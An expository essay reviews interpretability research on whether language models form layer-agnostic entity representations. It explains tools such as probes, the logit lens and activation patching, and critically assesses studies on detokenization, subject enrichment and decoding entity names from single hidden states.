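# Whether language models build layer-agnostic entity representations that can be isolated and manipulated

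## What the hypothesis says and the terms it needs

An entity representation is the internal vector, or set of vectors, that a large language model forms when it processes the name of a particular person, place, organisation or other thing. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, posit that such models "compute layer-agnostic entity representations that can be isolated and manipulated". One of their examples is the Eiffel Tower. The model's tokenizer, which cuts text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, splits that name into "Eif", "fel" and " tower". According to the hypothesis, one of the vectors the model computes for these pieces represents the tower as a whole, this vector works whichever layer, or stage of the computation, it comes from, and a researcher can extract and alter it.

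Morand and colleagues presented the paper in November 2025 at BlackboxNLP, a workshop on analysing and interpreting neural networks for language. "Layer-agnostic", "isolated" and "manipulated" can each mean several things, and evidence that the hypothesis is true under one meaning is often no evidence that it is true under another.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Language models process text as tokens, which are whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The models discussed here are transformers, the architecture behind most current language models. A transformer first looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, and then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a new vector at every token position, called a hidden state. Phi-2, the Microsoft model that Morand and colleagues use for much of their work, has 32 layers, and each hidden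 state is a list of 2,560 numbers. The three tokens of "Eiffel tower" therefore produce 99 vectors, counting the embeddings, and nothing in the architecture marks any of them as the one for the tower.

A layer does not compute its vectors afresh. It adds two updates to what was already there. For token position $i$ and layer $\ell$, leaving out some rescaling steps,

$$z_i^{\ell} = z_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}.$$

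Here $a_i^{\ell}$ is the output of attention, which brings in information from other positions, and $m_i^{\ell}$ is the output of a small feed-forward network, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, which transforms the vector at each position separately. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) unroll the formula to show that a hidden state equals the token's embedding plus every update that any layer has written so far. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. It makes the hypothesis somewhat plausible, because whatever an early layer writes stays in the sum until a later layer cancels it. But later updates may be much larger than early ones, or may encode the same content differently, so the architecture alone does not show whether the hypothesis is true.

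An entity mention is the text that names an entity. For example, "NYC" and "New York City" are two mentions of one entity. Most mentions span several tokens, so a researcher who wants one vector per mention has to choose a position, usually that of the last token. In a model that writes from left to right, each position can attend only to itself and to earlier positions. If "Eiffel tower" is split into three tokens, only the vector at the last one, " tower", can draw on all three. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) give this reason in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* for studying the last position of a name. Morand and colleagues adopt the convention from such studies of factual recall.

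This choice has drawbacks. The vector at " tower" can also contain information from any word before the name. The model uses the same vector to predict what comes after the name, so it never holds only information about the entity. Before the first layer, the vector is just the embedding of " tower", which is the same for the Eiffel Tower as for any other tower.

Older systems had a single vector where a transformer has 99. Word2Vec, a 2013 method, learned one fixed vector per word, and subtracting a capital's vector from its country's gave roughly the same result for many pairs. TransE, from the same year, built in this regularity by giving every entity and relation in a knowledge base a vector, so that the subject's vector plus the relation's is close to the object's. Morand and colleagues trace their question to this work, which researchers set aside for a time when newer models began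 to give each occurrence of a word its own vectors.

### Probes, the logit lens and activation patching

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict some property from a model's representations (Belinkov 2022, *Probing Classifiers*). In its common linear form the prediction is $\hat{y} = g(Wz + b)$, where $z$ is a hidden state, $W$ and $b$ are fitted on labelled examples, and $g$ turns the scores into probabilities. To study entities, a researcher might collect the hidden states at the last tokens of many mentions, label each as person, place or organisation, fit the probe, and test it on names outside the training set. If the probe succeeds, the information is available in $z$. But a flexible probe can also succeed on arbitrary labels, so Barez and colleagues recommend fitting the same probe to random labels and counting only how much better it does on the real ones.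 Failure is weak evidence that the information is absent, because a richer probe might have succeeded.

The logit lens needs no training. A transformer multiplies its final hidden state by the unembedding matrix $W_U$ to score every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. In 2020, the blogger nostalgebraist proposed applying the same matrix to hidden states from earlier layers. The scores in $W_U z^{\ell}$ show which tokens the model would favour if it stopped at layer $\ell$. Because the logit lens scores single tokens, it can produce "Eif" but never the full name. Morand and colleagues built the Entity Lens to get past that limit.

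The logit lens also assumes that the middle layers' outputs are in the format that the output matrix takes as input. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) introduces the tuned lens, which drops this assumption and fits a separate correction for each layer.

The logit lens uses the same decoder for every layer, while the tuned lens uses a different one for each. This difference matters because the hypothesis is about layer-agnostic representations.

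Activation patching changes a model's activations, meaning its hidden states and other intermediate values, and measures the effect on its output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the method with the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs the Colosseum prompt, overwrites a chosen activation with the saved one, and measures how far the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". Features the two prompts share, such as being in English and asking for a location, stay constant, so a shift suggests that the difference in landmark caused it.

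An activation is sufficient to restore an answer in a given setting if patching it in brings back an answer the run would otherwise lack, and necessary if overwriting it destroys an answer the run would otherwise give. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither implies the other, because when two components are each sufficient, overwriting one leaves the answer intact. A hidden state at layer 20 also includes information computed in earlier layers, so a successful patch there does not show where the model computed the information. Zhang and Nanda (2023) note in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* that the method is also called causal tracing and interchange intervention. They warn that conclusions can change with the choice of output measure and corrupted prompt.

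Of these tools, only patching directly tests what the model uses. A hidden state can hold information from earlier processing that no later layer uses, and a probe will still find it. For example, a probe for the Eiffel Tower's city might succeed at the name's position in a layer where the model has already passed that information to the end of the sentence and no longer draws on the name. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes this as the difference between availability and causal use. According to *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), inspecting the probe more closely does not help, because the features that align with its weights need not be those that drive the output. Conversely, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), which studies image models that count objects, argues that a vector can influence the output even where a probe recovers little from it.

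### Four senses of "layer-agnostic"

Morand and colleagues use "layer-agnostic" with varying degrees of confidence. In their introduction, they posit the property. After their main experiment, in which the model writes out names from single hidden states, they call it demonstrated because the model can process such a vector when they insert it at the embedding level. In their limitations section, they call it an assumption of the method, explaining that the model operates "within a single representation space". On a poster for the paper, they list the whole hypothesis among their conclusions. An experiment that assumes a shared space and then succeeds gives that assumption some support, so the reasoning need not be circular. How much support it gives depends on which of four properties is meant.

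| Sense | What has to hold | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Readable at every layer | For each layer, some reader that the researcher trains there recovers the entity | A layer where no reader beats its control, though readers succeed elsewhere |
| Readable by one reader | A reader from one layer recovers the entity at the others without retraining | The reader fails at a layer where a newly trained one succeeds |
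| Usable across layers | After a researcher inserts the vector at a different layer, the model still acts on that entity | The output follows the entity when the vector goes back in at its own layer, but not at another |
| Unchanged across layers | The vector keeps nearly the same direction: the cosine between its versions at two layers stays near 1 | A cosine well below 1 for the same mention at two layers |

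Having one reader that works at all layers is a stronger condition than the entity being readable at every layer, because each layer might need its own reader. Suppose each layer rotated its vectors by a different angle. A reader trained on one layer would learn to undo that layer's rotation, but would give meaningless output when applied to another layer.

If a model can use entity vectors across layers, part of the model can serve as a single decoder for vectors from any layer. Each vector is inserted at the same layer, with the same prompt that makes the model name whatever the vector represents, and the remaining layers decode it. A linear probe might still fail to transfer across layers, because the remaining layers can compute far more than a probe can. A probe that does transfer does not show that the model can use the vectors, since the probe may track a component that the later layers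 ignore.

If an entity's vector were identical at two layers, any reader that worked at one would work at the other, and swapping one version for the other would change nothing. Similarity in direction is a much weaker property, and the cosine between the two vectors doesn't settle whether a reader will carry over. Suppose all hidden states share a component of length 10, and the part identifying the entity has length 1 and points in perpendicular directions at the two layers, both perpendicular to the shared component. The cosine between the two vectors is 100/101, about 0.99, yet a reader for the identifying part at one layer gets no signal from it at the other. Now suppose the identifying part is the same at both layers, with length 1, and each layer adds unrelated material of length 2, all at right angles. The cosine is only 1/5, but a reader that measures the identifying part works at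 both layers.

All four senses need a stated range of layers, because "every layer" literally includes the embedding. There, the vector at " tower" contains no information from "Eif" and "fel", so it doesn't determine which tower the text names.

### What "isolated" and "manipulated" can mean

Anyone with access to a model can copy a hidden state, so extracting one does not show that an entity representation has been isolated. The claim of isolation is meaningful only if the copy is free of some dependence or of other information mixed into it.

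Isolation from other tokens means that one vector is enough to identify the entity. It fails if a reader can recover the name only when it also has the neighbouring positions. Isolation from context means that the vector represents the entity but not the sentence around it. It fails if a reader recovers different things from the vectors for the same name in two sentences, or if a transplanted vector carries details of its original sentence. Morand and colleagues expect a good deal of contextual noise in the vectors and train a linear map, $Wz + b$, to remove it.

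Isolation from other attributes is more demanding. It requires that what identifies the tower be separable from what the model associates with it, such as its city or height, and it fails if the city can't be changed without also changing the height or the name. A model may not have an identity for the tower beyond these associations. None of these forms of isolation implies another. For example, a vector that suffices on its own may still contain a lot of context, and removing that context may still leave the name and city inseparable.

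"Manipulated" covers three operations. In the mildest, a researcher applies a map to the vector and reads the result. Morand and colleagues do this by training a linear map from a landmark's vector to the vector of its country. If the map fit the landmarks in its training set but sent new ones to the wrong countries, that would be evidence against the claim that the vectors can be manipulated this way. Even if the map works on new landmarks, the model may not perform any such step itself.

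Replacement is activation patching with a whole entity vector. If the Colosseum's vector replaces the Eiffel Tower's, the model should continue as if the text had named the Colosseum. The claim fails if the output still describes the Eiffel Tower, or if it matches the Colosseum on location but not on age. Such a failure must be interpreted carefully, though, because the positions of "Eif" and "fel" still carry the old name and later tokens can attend to them directly.

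Editing alters part of the vector, typically by adding a direction $v$ at some strength $\alpha$, so that $\tilde{z} = z + \alpha v$. The aim is to change one thing about the entity, and the claim fails if nothing changes or if much else changes too. Replacing entity $A$ with entity $B$ is the special case $v = z_B - z_A$ with $\alpha = 1$, which carries over everything in $B$'s vector, including context. Replacement can therefore succeed even if we cannot edit the city without changing the height. Barez and colleagues point out that, in general, a successful edit made by adding a direction is evidence of causal influence, but the direction may act on several features at once, so the edit does not by itself explain how the model produces the change.

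## How a name of several tokens becomes one vector

The three tokens of "Eiffel tower" enter the first layer as unrelated embeddings. On the usual account, attention in the early layers carries information about "Eif" and "fel" to the position of " tower", and the MLPs then add facts associated with the combination, such as that it is in Paris. Researchers call the first step detokenization, because it undoes the tokenizer's splitting, and the second subject enrichment. The evidence for the two is uneven, because much of the most precise work on detokenization uses ordinary English words, while the work on enrichment uses names.

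### Subject enrichment

The idea of enrichment comes from Geva and colleagues, who studied how two older models, the 48-layer version of GPT-2 and the 28-layer GPT-J, complete factual prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by". For each model, they used about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly. At each layer, they applied the logit lens to the hidden state at the subject's last token and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man" at layer 40 of GPT-2, these included "Marvel", "Ultron", "Tony" and "Stark".

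To measure this, they gathered Wikipedia paragraphs about each subject, dropped the common words, and calculated what share of the 50 tokens appeared among the rest. This share, called the attributes rate, climbed through the layers to nearly 50% at the subject's last token. It stayed much lower at the subject's first token and at the token after the subject. The embeddings can't account for the rise, because even the best of a subject's token embeddings reached only 19.3% on average in GPT-2 and 28.6% in GPT-J, and the mean of the embeddings reached 4.1% and 11.5%.

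Geva and colleagues then zeroed the attention updates and, separately, the MLP updates at the last subject token over ten consecutive layers. They concluded that the enrichment comes mainly from the early MLPs. The model also uses the enriched representation. When they blocked the end of the prompt from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the correct answer fell by up to 60%.

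But the attributes rate counts related words, so it can be high for a vector that captures only the general topic. For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, GPT-2's top tokens included "Thailand" and "Bangkok" alongside "Indonesia" and "Jakarta". Because every prompt concerned a fact the model gets right, the results also may not extend to obscure names.

### How attention and MLPs join the pieces

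For attention to join the right pieces, it has to favour earlier tokens that are close by and that belong with the current one. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, found both preferences in the weights of GPT-2's first layer, without running the model on any text. They split the attention score between token $i$ and an earlier token $j$ into six terms, one of which depends on position only through a scaling factor:

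$$T_{i,j,h} = \frac{e_i W_h e_j^{\top}}{\sigma_i \sigma_j}.$$

Here $e_i$ and $e_j$ are the token embeddings, $W_h$ combines the query and key weights of attention head $h$, and $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma_j$ are the scaling factors from layer normalisation. In one head, the earlier tokens that score highest for " Jackson" are " Peter", " Jesse" and " Michael". In another, "Liber" scores highest for "tarian". Two other terms depend on position and favour nearby tokens.

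Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, traced the process causally in Llama-2-7B, a 32-layer model from Meta. They took 8,933 English words that the tokenizer keeps whole and split them artificially, so that "poor" became "po" and "or". The model's vector for the unsplit word then provided a reference. They measured success by canonicity, the cosine at layer 30 between the vector at the last piece and the vector for the whole word. In the top fifth of splits by canonicity, the model's most likely next token was the same as after the whole word 78% of the time, compared with 24% in the bottom fifth.

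They then built more than 12,000 pairs of splits, each with one success and one failure that share a piece. For example, "po" + "or" works while "err" + "or" does not. The last piece is identical, so the difference must reach it from the first piece, through attention. Copying the attention output of layer 1 (the second layer, since Busigin and Pinter count from zero) from the successful run into the failed one closed 53% of the gap between them, meaning that the failed run moved about halfway towards representing "poor". When they repeated the test on ordinary phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat", with a slightly adapted measure, the patch closed only 6%.

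The other pairs share their first piece, such as "folder" and "food", both split after "fo". For these pairs, the attention patch closed 1% of the gap, while patching the MLP output of the same layer closed 53%. So attention delivers a signal about the first piece, and the MLP combines it with the last piece. Three attention heads carry most of this signal, and the vectors they write are not yet close to the whole word's embedding, with an average cosine similarity of only 0.05.

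Longer words take more layers. For words of two pieces, the hidden state at layer 2 closed 80% of the gap, but for words of six pieces this took until layer 6, and the middle pieces passed on information from the first. Busigin and Pinter found the same two stages in all twelve models they examined. Models that encode position by rotation, as Llama does, reached the 80% mark within one to five layers, while models with a learned vector for each absolute position took five to ten.

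They also built a probe for whether a split will succeed. Its direction is the difference between the mean vectors of successful and failed splits,

$$\hat{d} = \frac{\mu_{\text{successful}} - \mu_{\text{failed}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{successful}} - \mu_{\text{failed}} \rVert},$$

and the score of a new split is its projection onto $\hat{d}$. At layer 2 of Llama-2-7B this gave an AUROC of 0.94 for words on their own and 0.97 for words in sentences. AUROC is the probability that the probe ranks a random success above a random failure, so 0.5 is chance, which is about where the probe landed with shuffled labels. But they discarded the middle 60% of splits to sharpen the contrast, and the probe would probably do worse on typical words. It also predicts whether the model will recognise a word, and gives no information about which word.

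There is some disagreement about what the MLP does. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, argue that the MLPs retrieve words from an "inner lexicon" larger than the tokenizer's vocabulary. They fed Llama-2-7B misspelt words and compared each MLP's output with the model's input embeddings. For 70% of the words, at least one MLP's output was closest to the embedding of the correct spelling, usually a few layers before the hidden state was. They then split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and removed only the MLP outputs that matched the whole word, in about 5% of layers. The share of words they could read from the hidden state fell from 85% to 18%, whereas removing the same number of randomly chosen MLP outputs barely changed it.

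A similar test used country names. With the name split in two, the model completed "The capital of [country] is" correctly 88% of the time. Removing random MLP outputs lowered this to 74%, and removing those that matched the country's name lowered it to 41%. The test is useful evidence because it concerns names and measures the model's answers rather than relying on the researchers' reading of a vector.

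Busigin and Pinter argue that the MLP composes the word continuously rather than retrieving it, because canonicity rises smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95 as they scale the layer-1 MLP output from zero to its normal strength. This may not settle the matter, since they scale the vector after the MLP has produced it. Scaling up a vector retrieved from a stored lexicon could raise canonicity just as smoothly.

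### Feeding the assembled vector back in

Kaplan and colleagues first tested whether the model separates words from non-words. They made non-words by shuffling the pieces of 10,000 real words while keeping prefixes at the front and suffixes at the end. A classifier that labels each vector by its four nearest neighbours told the two groups apart with 89% accuracy at layer 13 of Llama-2-7B. Its accuracy was only 61% when it used the second-to-last piece, so the difference depends on the word being complete, not just on familiar sequences of pieces.

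Next they checked whether the vector identifies the particular word. They split single-token words into two to five pieces and looked for the input embedding closest to the last piece's hidden state. At layer 15, the closest embedding was the original word's in more than 80% of cases, and 93.2% of words matched in at least one layer. For misspelt words, the match rate peaked at about 40%.

Most names, like long or rare words, have no single embedding to compare with. For these, Kaplan and colleagues took the hidden state at the word's last token, substituted it for the input embedding of X in the prompt "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)", and let the model continue. This technique belongs to Patchscopes, a family of methods that decode a hidden state by inserting it into another prompt. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, Llama-2-7B wrote out the complete word 64% of the time, although it had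 never received such a vector as input in training. The rate fell for vectors from later layers. Overall, the model reproduced 77.4% of the words from at least one layer's vector.

For words, this is a fairly direct test of whether a vector is usable across layers, since the vector moves from layer 5 or later to the start of the model. Morand and colleagues later did something similar with names, using a learned prompt, and their best models wrote out up to 65% of the names in full. The 22.6% of words that failed are harder to interpret. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that these words may be missing from the inner lexicon, but the model might instead represent them in a form that its first layers can't process.

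Repeating a word is also less demanding than using it. Kaplan and colleagues tested whether a model could use the assembled vectors by adding multi-token words to its vocabulary, each with a single new embedding built from the word's assembled vector. They used words already in the vocabulary to fit a linear map from each source layer's hidden states to embeddings, then applied the map to the new word's vector. They then trained a further linear correction with the rest of the model frozen. On Wikipedia text, the expanded model predicted the next token correctly 51.9% of the time, against 52.2% for the original model. Accuracy was 47.3% when they instead averaged the embeddings of each word's pieces.

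An assembled vector can therefore replace a word in running text, at least after translation. This is good evidence that the vector can be isolated from other tokens, because the model can no longer attend to the separate pieces. It is weaker evidence that all layers share a format, because each layer had its own translation map.

### What happens to the original tokens

If the vector at " Wars" comes to represent *Star Wars*, it might keep a record of " Star" and " Wars" or replace that record with something else. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes to recover tokens from hidden states in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. Each probe handled one layer and one offset, such as the current token or the one before it. They trained the probes on 428,000 tokens of general text, and their main test for Llama-2-7B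 used 5,063 factual prompts that the model completes correctly.

At the last token of a subject's name, the probes' accuracy in identifying the current and preceding tokens dropped sharply in the early layers. Feucht and colleagues call this drop token erasure. It did not occur at earlier tokens of the same names or at other tokens in the prompts. They also found it at the last tokens of names in Wikipedia articles and of about 80,000 multi-token words, which suggests that the early layers treat names and multi-token words similarly.

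The term "erasure" is somewhat misleading, because information about the tokens must still be there in some form even when the probes fail to recover it. Kaplan and colleagues got the same model to write out most multi-token words from a single vector, within the range of layers where Feucht and colleagues measure erasure. The most likely explanation is that the vector changes from a record of tokens into something that identifies the whole unit, from which later layers can produce the tokens again.

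Feucht and colleagues tried to use erasure to list the units a model recognises. They scored each sequence by how much the probability of its own tokens fell between layers 1 and 9, and subtracted any fall for tokens outside the sequence. For Llama-2-7B, this produced about 1,800 sequences from 500 Wikipedia articles, of which 44.9% were multi-token words or names. But the list contained fewer than 2% of the multi-token words in those articles. For Llama-3-8B, only 5% of the sequences were words or names, and many of the rest were longer expressions. Erasure is therefore clear on average but doesn't reliably show whether the model has formed a unit in a particular case.

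### From units to entities

A model can recognise a name as a unit without identifying the entity it refers to. "Georgia" names both a country and an American state, while "Māori All Blacks" and "New Zealand Maori Rugby" name the same team. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) tests whether hidden states depend on the entity or on the wording, using five models (GPT-2, two sizes of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral) and about 160,000 sentences with labelled mentions.

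If mentions of an entity form a cluster, most vectors near the cluster's centre should belong to that entity (purity), and most of the entity's vectors should lie near the centre (inverse purity). Sakata and colleagues combined the two into one score from 0 to 1. They plotted this score against how ambiguous the mentions were, or how much the names for one entity differed in spelling, and summarised each curve by the area under it. The best layer of each model reached an area of about 0.8 to 0.9 for ambiguous names and 0.66 to 0.8 for entities with varied names. FastText, an older method that produces fixed word vectors, did much worse on both.

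The separation appears early. In Llama-2-7B, the score for ambiguous names rose from 0.38 at layer 0 to 0.87 at layer 8, and the score for varied names rose from 0.3 to 0.81. The vectors for the two Georgias, for example, are mixed together at layer 0 and clearly apart by layer 8. The score for varied names declined again in later layers, possibly because the model then uses the vectors to predict the next word. Clustering also failed when an entity's names had little in common. For entities with names as different as "Saski Baskonia" and "Taugrés", two names for the same Spanish basketball team, the score in Llama-2-7B was around 0.5.

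Two design choices probably improve the clustering. Sakata and colleagues gave the model each sentence twice and took the vector from the second reading, so that the vector could reflect the whole sentence. They also reduced the vectors to 20 dimensions with linear discriminant analysis, which uses the entity labels to find directions that separate the entities. The reduction was justified because random vectors scored almost perfectly in high dimensions. Still, the entities separate within a fitted subspace, and mentions of one entity may not be close together in the full hidden state.

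The clusters seem to have some connection with behaviour. In a small test with prompts such as "[X] was founded in", Llama-2-7B gave the same answer for different names of an organisation 71% of the time when the names were similar and 39% when they were not. But dissimilar names could also cause inconsistent answers for other reasons, such as one of them being rare. In a more direct test, Sakata and colleagues inserted a mention's vector into a prompt that asked which of two entities it referred to. With vectors from early layers, Llama-2-13B chose correctly about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It did only slightly better on entities with better-separated clusters (a correlation of 0.18).

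A less demanding task is to find where mentions begin and end, without identifying them. Morand, Tomeh and colleagues (2025), in *ToMMeR*, built a detector for this with fewer than 300,000 trained parameters, which takes hidden states from one layer of a frozen model. For two tokens $i$ and $j$ it computes a matching score

$$m_{ij} = \cos(W_Q z_i, W_K z_j),$$

with learned matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$. A logistic formula then combines the match between a span's first and last tokens, the strongest and weakest matches inside the span, and one learned value each for the last token and the token after it. They trained the detector on 45,889 passages in which GPT-3.5 had marked mentions, and used only the boundaries of the marks.

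ToMMeR, attached to layer 6 of the 16 layers in Llama-3.2-1B, found 92.6% of the annotated mentions in 13 benchmarks it had not trained on. Recall ranged from 98.6% on one benchmark to 42% on another, whose annotators include words like "the" in a mention. Only 23% of the spans it proposed were in the annotations, but the benchmarks label a limited set of entity types and often leave out names inside longer names. When GPT-4.1-mini judged the proposed spans against Wikipedia's definition of an entity, precision was about 92%. Five human annotators agreed with 87% of a sample of its judgements, though agreement beyond chance was modest (Cohen's kappa of 0.36). *ToMMeR* (2026), the version published at the ACL conference, estimates precision at 90%.

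When the team trained a separate detector for each layer of Llama-3.2-1B, performance was close to its best from the first layer onward and fell noticeably only at the last. Sakata's clusters form later, which makes sense because detecting boundaries is an easier task. A detector may be able to use capital letters and typical name endings, and ToMMeR compares vectors at several positions, so it can succeed without any single vector representing the whole name. Boundaries are readable at every layer of Llama-3.2-1B, but the evidence that identity is readable comes from other models and starts at somewhat later layers.

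### Whether the vector is ever complete

In an appendix to the paper that proposes the hypothesis, Morand and colleagues looked for the point in Phi-2 where an entity's vector is finished. They first compared the vector at the last token of a name with the outputs of the model's attention and MLP sublayers. No layer stood out in the one result they show, for a sentence about the footballer Joao Manuel Pinto, and they describe that result as typical. They then zeroed the output of one attention or MLP sublayer, recomputed the vector, and measured its similarity to the original. They report, without giving figures, that only the first layer had an effect. They conclude that there is "no clear location" where the representation is completed. They describe a smooth, iterative process and suggest that training may lead the model to develop redundant circuits.

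This does not necessarily conflict with an assembly step at layer 1, because Busigin and Pinter's patches test whether a component is sufficient to produce the right word, while Morand's knockouts test whether it is necessary. If several MLPs are redundant, each can be sufficient without being necessary. Geva and colleagues removed ten layers at a time, which leaves fewer layers to compensate.

When Busigin and Pinter switched off single MLPs, their results were much like Morand's. Removing the MLP output at layer 1 lowered canonicity from 0.95 to 0.78, removing it at layer 0 did similar damage, and after layer 3 the effect was negligible. The results still differ on the second layer, possibly because of differences between the models or between words and names. Busigin and Pinter exclude proper names and say they can't tell whether their mechanism applies to names. But the difference between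 words and names can't fully explain Morand's result, since Feucht and Sakata both found large early changes with names.

Redundancy can't be the whole explanation either, because most words became unreadable when Kaplan and colleagues removed MLP outputs in only about 5% of layers, one or two out of 32. The difference is that they chose the layers separately for each word. If the layer that matters varies from name to name, switching off any one layer for all names will have little effect on average, and the process will look smooth even if it is abrupt for each name.

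Morand and colleagues compared whole vectors, which can stay similar even if the part that identifies the entity is lost. They did not test whether the name could still be decoded after a knockout.

Their conclusion is plausible if "completed" means that the vector stops changing. Geva's attributes rate keeps rising through most of the model, well after Sakata's clusters have formed. But the layer-agnostic hypothesis only requires that the vector identify the entity from some layer onward, even if the vector keeps changing. In Llama-2-7B, this seems to happen within roughly the first quarter of the layers. A better test for Phi-2 would be to switch off several adjacent early layers at the last token of a name and check whether the model can still write out the name from the resulting vector.

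## Recovering an entity's name from a single hidden state

If the vector at " tower" identifies the Eiffel Tower, the model may be able to turn that one vector back into the words "Eiffel tower". Morand and colleagues test this in their main experiment. They take a vector from one run of a model, feed it into a new run, and count how often the model writes out the entity's full name.

### The procedure

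For a given model and layer $\ell$, the experiment works as follows:

1. Run the model on a sentence that contains a labelled name, and save the hidden state $z^{\ell}$ at the name's last token.
2. Start a new run. Put $z^{\ell}$ where a token's embedding would normally go, so that it enters at the bottom of the model and passes through every layer.
3. Give the model one more input vector, the task vector $\theta_{\ell}$. It does the job of a written instruction such as "write out this name".
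4. Let the model generate text.
5. Count a success only if the output equals the original name in full. The share of successes is the exact match rate.

This is called uncontextual decoding. In contextual decoding, the new run also includes the original sentence, so the model can copy the name from it.

The task vector is the only thing they train, and the model's own weights stay fixed. If the name consists of the tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$, training minimises

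$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_\ell) = -\sum_{(z^{\ell},\,t)} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \log p\left(t_k \mid z^{\ell}, \theta_\ell, t_1, \dots, t_{k-1}\right),$$

where the outer sum runs over the names in the training set. The loss is low when the model gives each token of the name a high probability. Morand and colleagues fit a separate task vector for each layer, with 15 passes through the training data.

The task vector is the same for every name, so in uncontextual decoding any difference between two outputs must come from $z^{\ell}$. In Phi-2 the task vector has only 2,560 numbers, which leaves little room for it to memorise names. But the whole model decodes $z^{\ell}$, and its weights already store a great many names. A success therefore means that $z^{\ell}$ and the model's memory are together enough to produce the name, but $z^{\ell}$ need not contain the spelling.

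Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Future Lens*, had already used a learned prompt to read several tokens from one hidden state, though they predicted upcoming tokens rather than recovering earlier ones. Their prompt had ten learned vectors for each layer of GPT-J, and they inserted the hidden state at the same layer it came from. At the best layer, halfway up the model, they predicted the token after next correctly more than 48% of the time, compared with 20.1% for a baseline that relied on common token pairs. Linear predictors trained on the same hidden states did much worse than the learned prompt.

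Morand and colleagues took entity names from CoNLL-2003, a standard benchmark for finding names in news text. Their training set has 22,449 examples covering 7,820 different names, and their test set has 11,120 examples covering 2,521. The typical name is three tokens long. They don't report how many test names also occur in the training set. The average test name occurs more than four times in the test set, so common names presumably strongly affect the exact match rate.

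The experiments covered six Pythia models and three Microsoft models, Phi-1.5, Phi-2 and Phi-3. The Pythia models range from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters and were all trained on the same text.

### Results without the original sentence

The best models (Pythia-6.9B, Phi-2 and Phi-3) wrote out up to 65% of the names exactly. Larger models generally did better. Vectors from the middle layers worked best, ranging from layer 7 of 32 in Pythia-6.9B to layer 22 of 32 in Phi-2.

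Some of this success requires no entity representation. Given only the plain embedding of the last token, which contains nothing from the rest of the name, Phi-2 still wrote out 33% of the names. Single-token names account for part of that figure, but only 13% of the test mentions are single tokens under Pythia's tokenizer, so the model must have guessed many longer names from their endings. Phi-2's layers therefore add about 31 percentage points to what can be recovered from the last token's embedding alone.

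To find out which names the models can recover, the researchers grouped names by length in tokens and by how often the exact string occurs in the Pile, Pythia's training corpus. Frequency mattered more than length, though the two are correlated. Morand and colleagues report on their poster that the models reconstruct very frequent names exactly, whatever their length, and they describe common names as "(almost) part of the Vocabulary".

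These counts are only a rough measure of how much a model has learned about an entity. The Phi models learned from different text. The counts also include uses of a string that don't refer to the entity, so the count for "Major", a former British prime minister's surname, includes every ordinary use of the capitalised word.

It is also unclear whether the model forms a less informative vector for a rare name or forms a good vector and then fails to write the name out. Morand and colleagues tried to settle this in a supplementary experiment by adjusting a random input vector until the model, prompted with the usual task vector, wrote out a chosen name. They report that this works for almost any name of reasonable length, but they give no figures. A single vector can therefore hold a rare name, and the model can write the name out from it. They conclude that the model could store rare names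 in full at the last token but doesn't.

I don't think this conclusion follows, because the optimisation searches for a vector that produces the name. That vector may look nothing like the hidden states the model forms when it reads text. The hidden state for a rare name could still identify the entity in a form that the model's first layers can't process.

### Results with the original sentence

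Phi-2 reached 93% with vectors from layer 20 when the sentence was available. This task is much easier because the vector only has to indicate which name to copy. The model still has to locate the start of that name, and the boundary information that Morand and colleagues detected with ToMMeR could explain how it finds the right span.

It is hard to say how much of the 93% depends on the vector. The average text is 26 tokens long and may contain just one or two names, so a model instructed to "copy a name" would sometimes be right whatever vector it received. The researchers could have measured this by inserting the vector of an unrelated name, but they don't report doing so.

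They did swap the task vectors between the two settings, using Phi-2 at layer 20:

| Task vector | Exact match without the sentence | Exact match with the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without the sentence | 64% | 15% |
| Trained with the sentence | 41% | 93% |
| Random | 0% | 0% |

Morand and colleagues summarise this as a 50% drop in performance, but the drop differs greatly between the two directions. The task vector trained with the sentence keeps about two thirds of the achievable performance when the sentence is missing. It seems to encode a fairly general instruction to name the entity, which the model can follow from memory when there is no sentence to copy the name from.

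The task vector trained without the sentence keeps only about a sixth. Its 15% is also far below the 64% it achieves without the sentence, so the extra text must interfere, possibly because nothing came before the inserted vector during training. The researchers take the partial transfer as a sign that both settings activate some of the same circuits, but two different circuits could also respond to the same instruction. Telling these explanations apart would require activation patching.

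### Whether the mechanism is specific to entities

Morand and colleagues argue that models have specific mechanisms for entities. Their main evidence is a control experiment with Phi-2. They replaced the names in their data with random three-token sequences from the same text, each ending at the end of a word, and trained new task vectors for these sequences. Phi-2 reconstructed only 9% of the sequences without the sentence and 19% with it.

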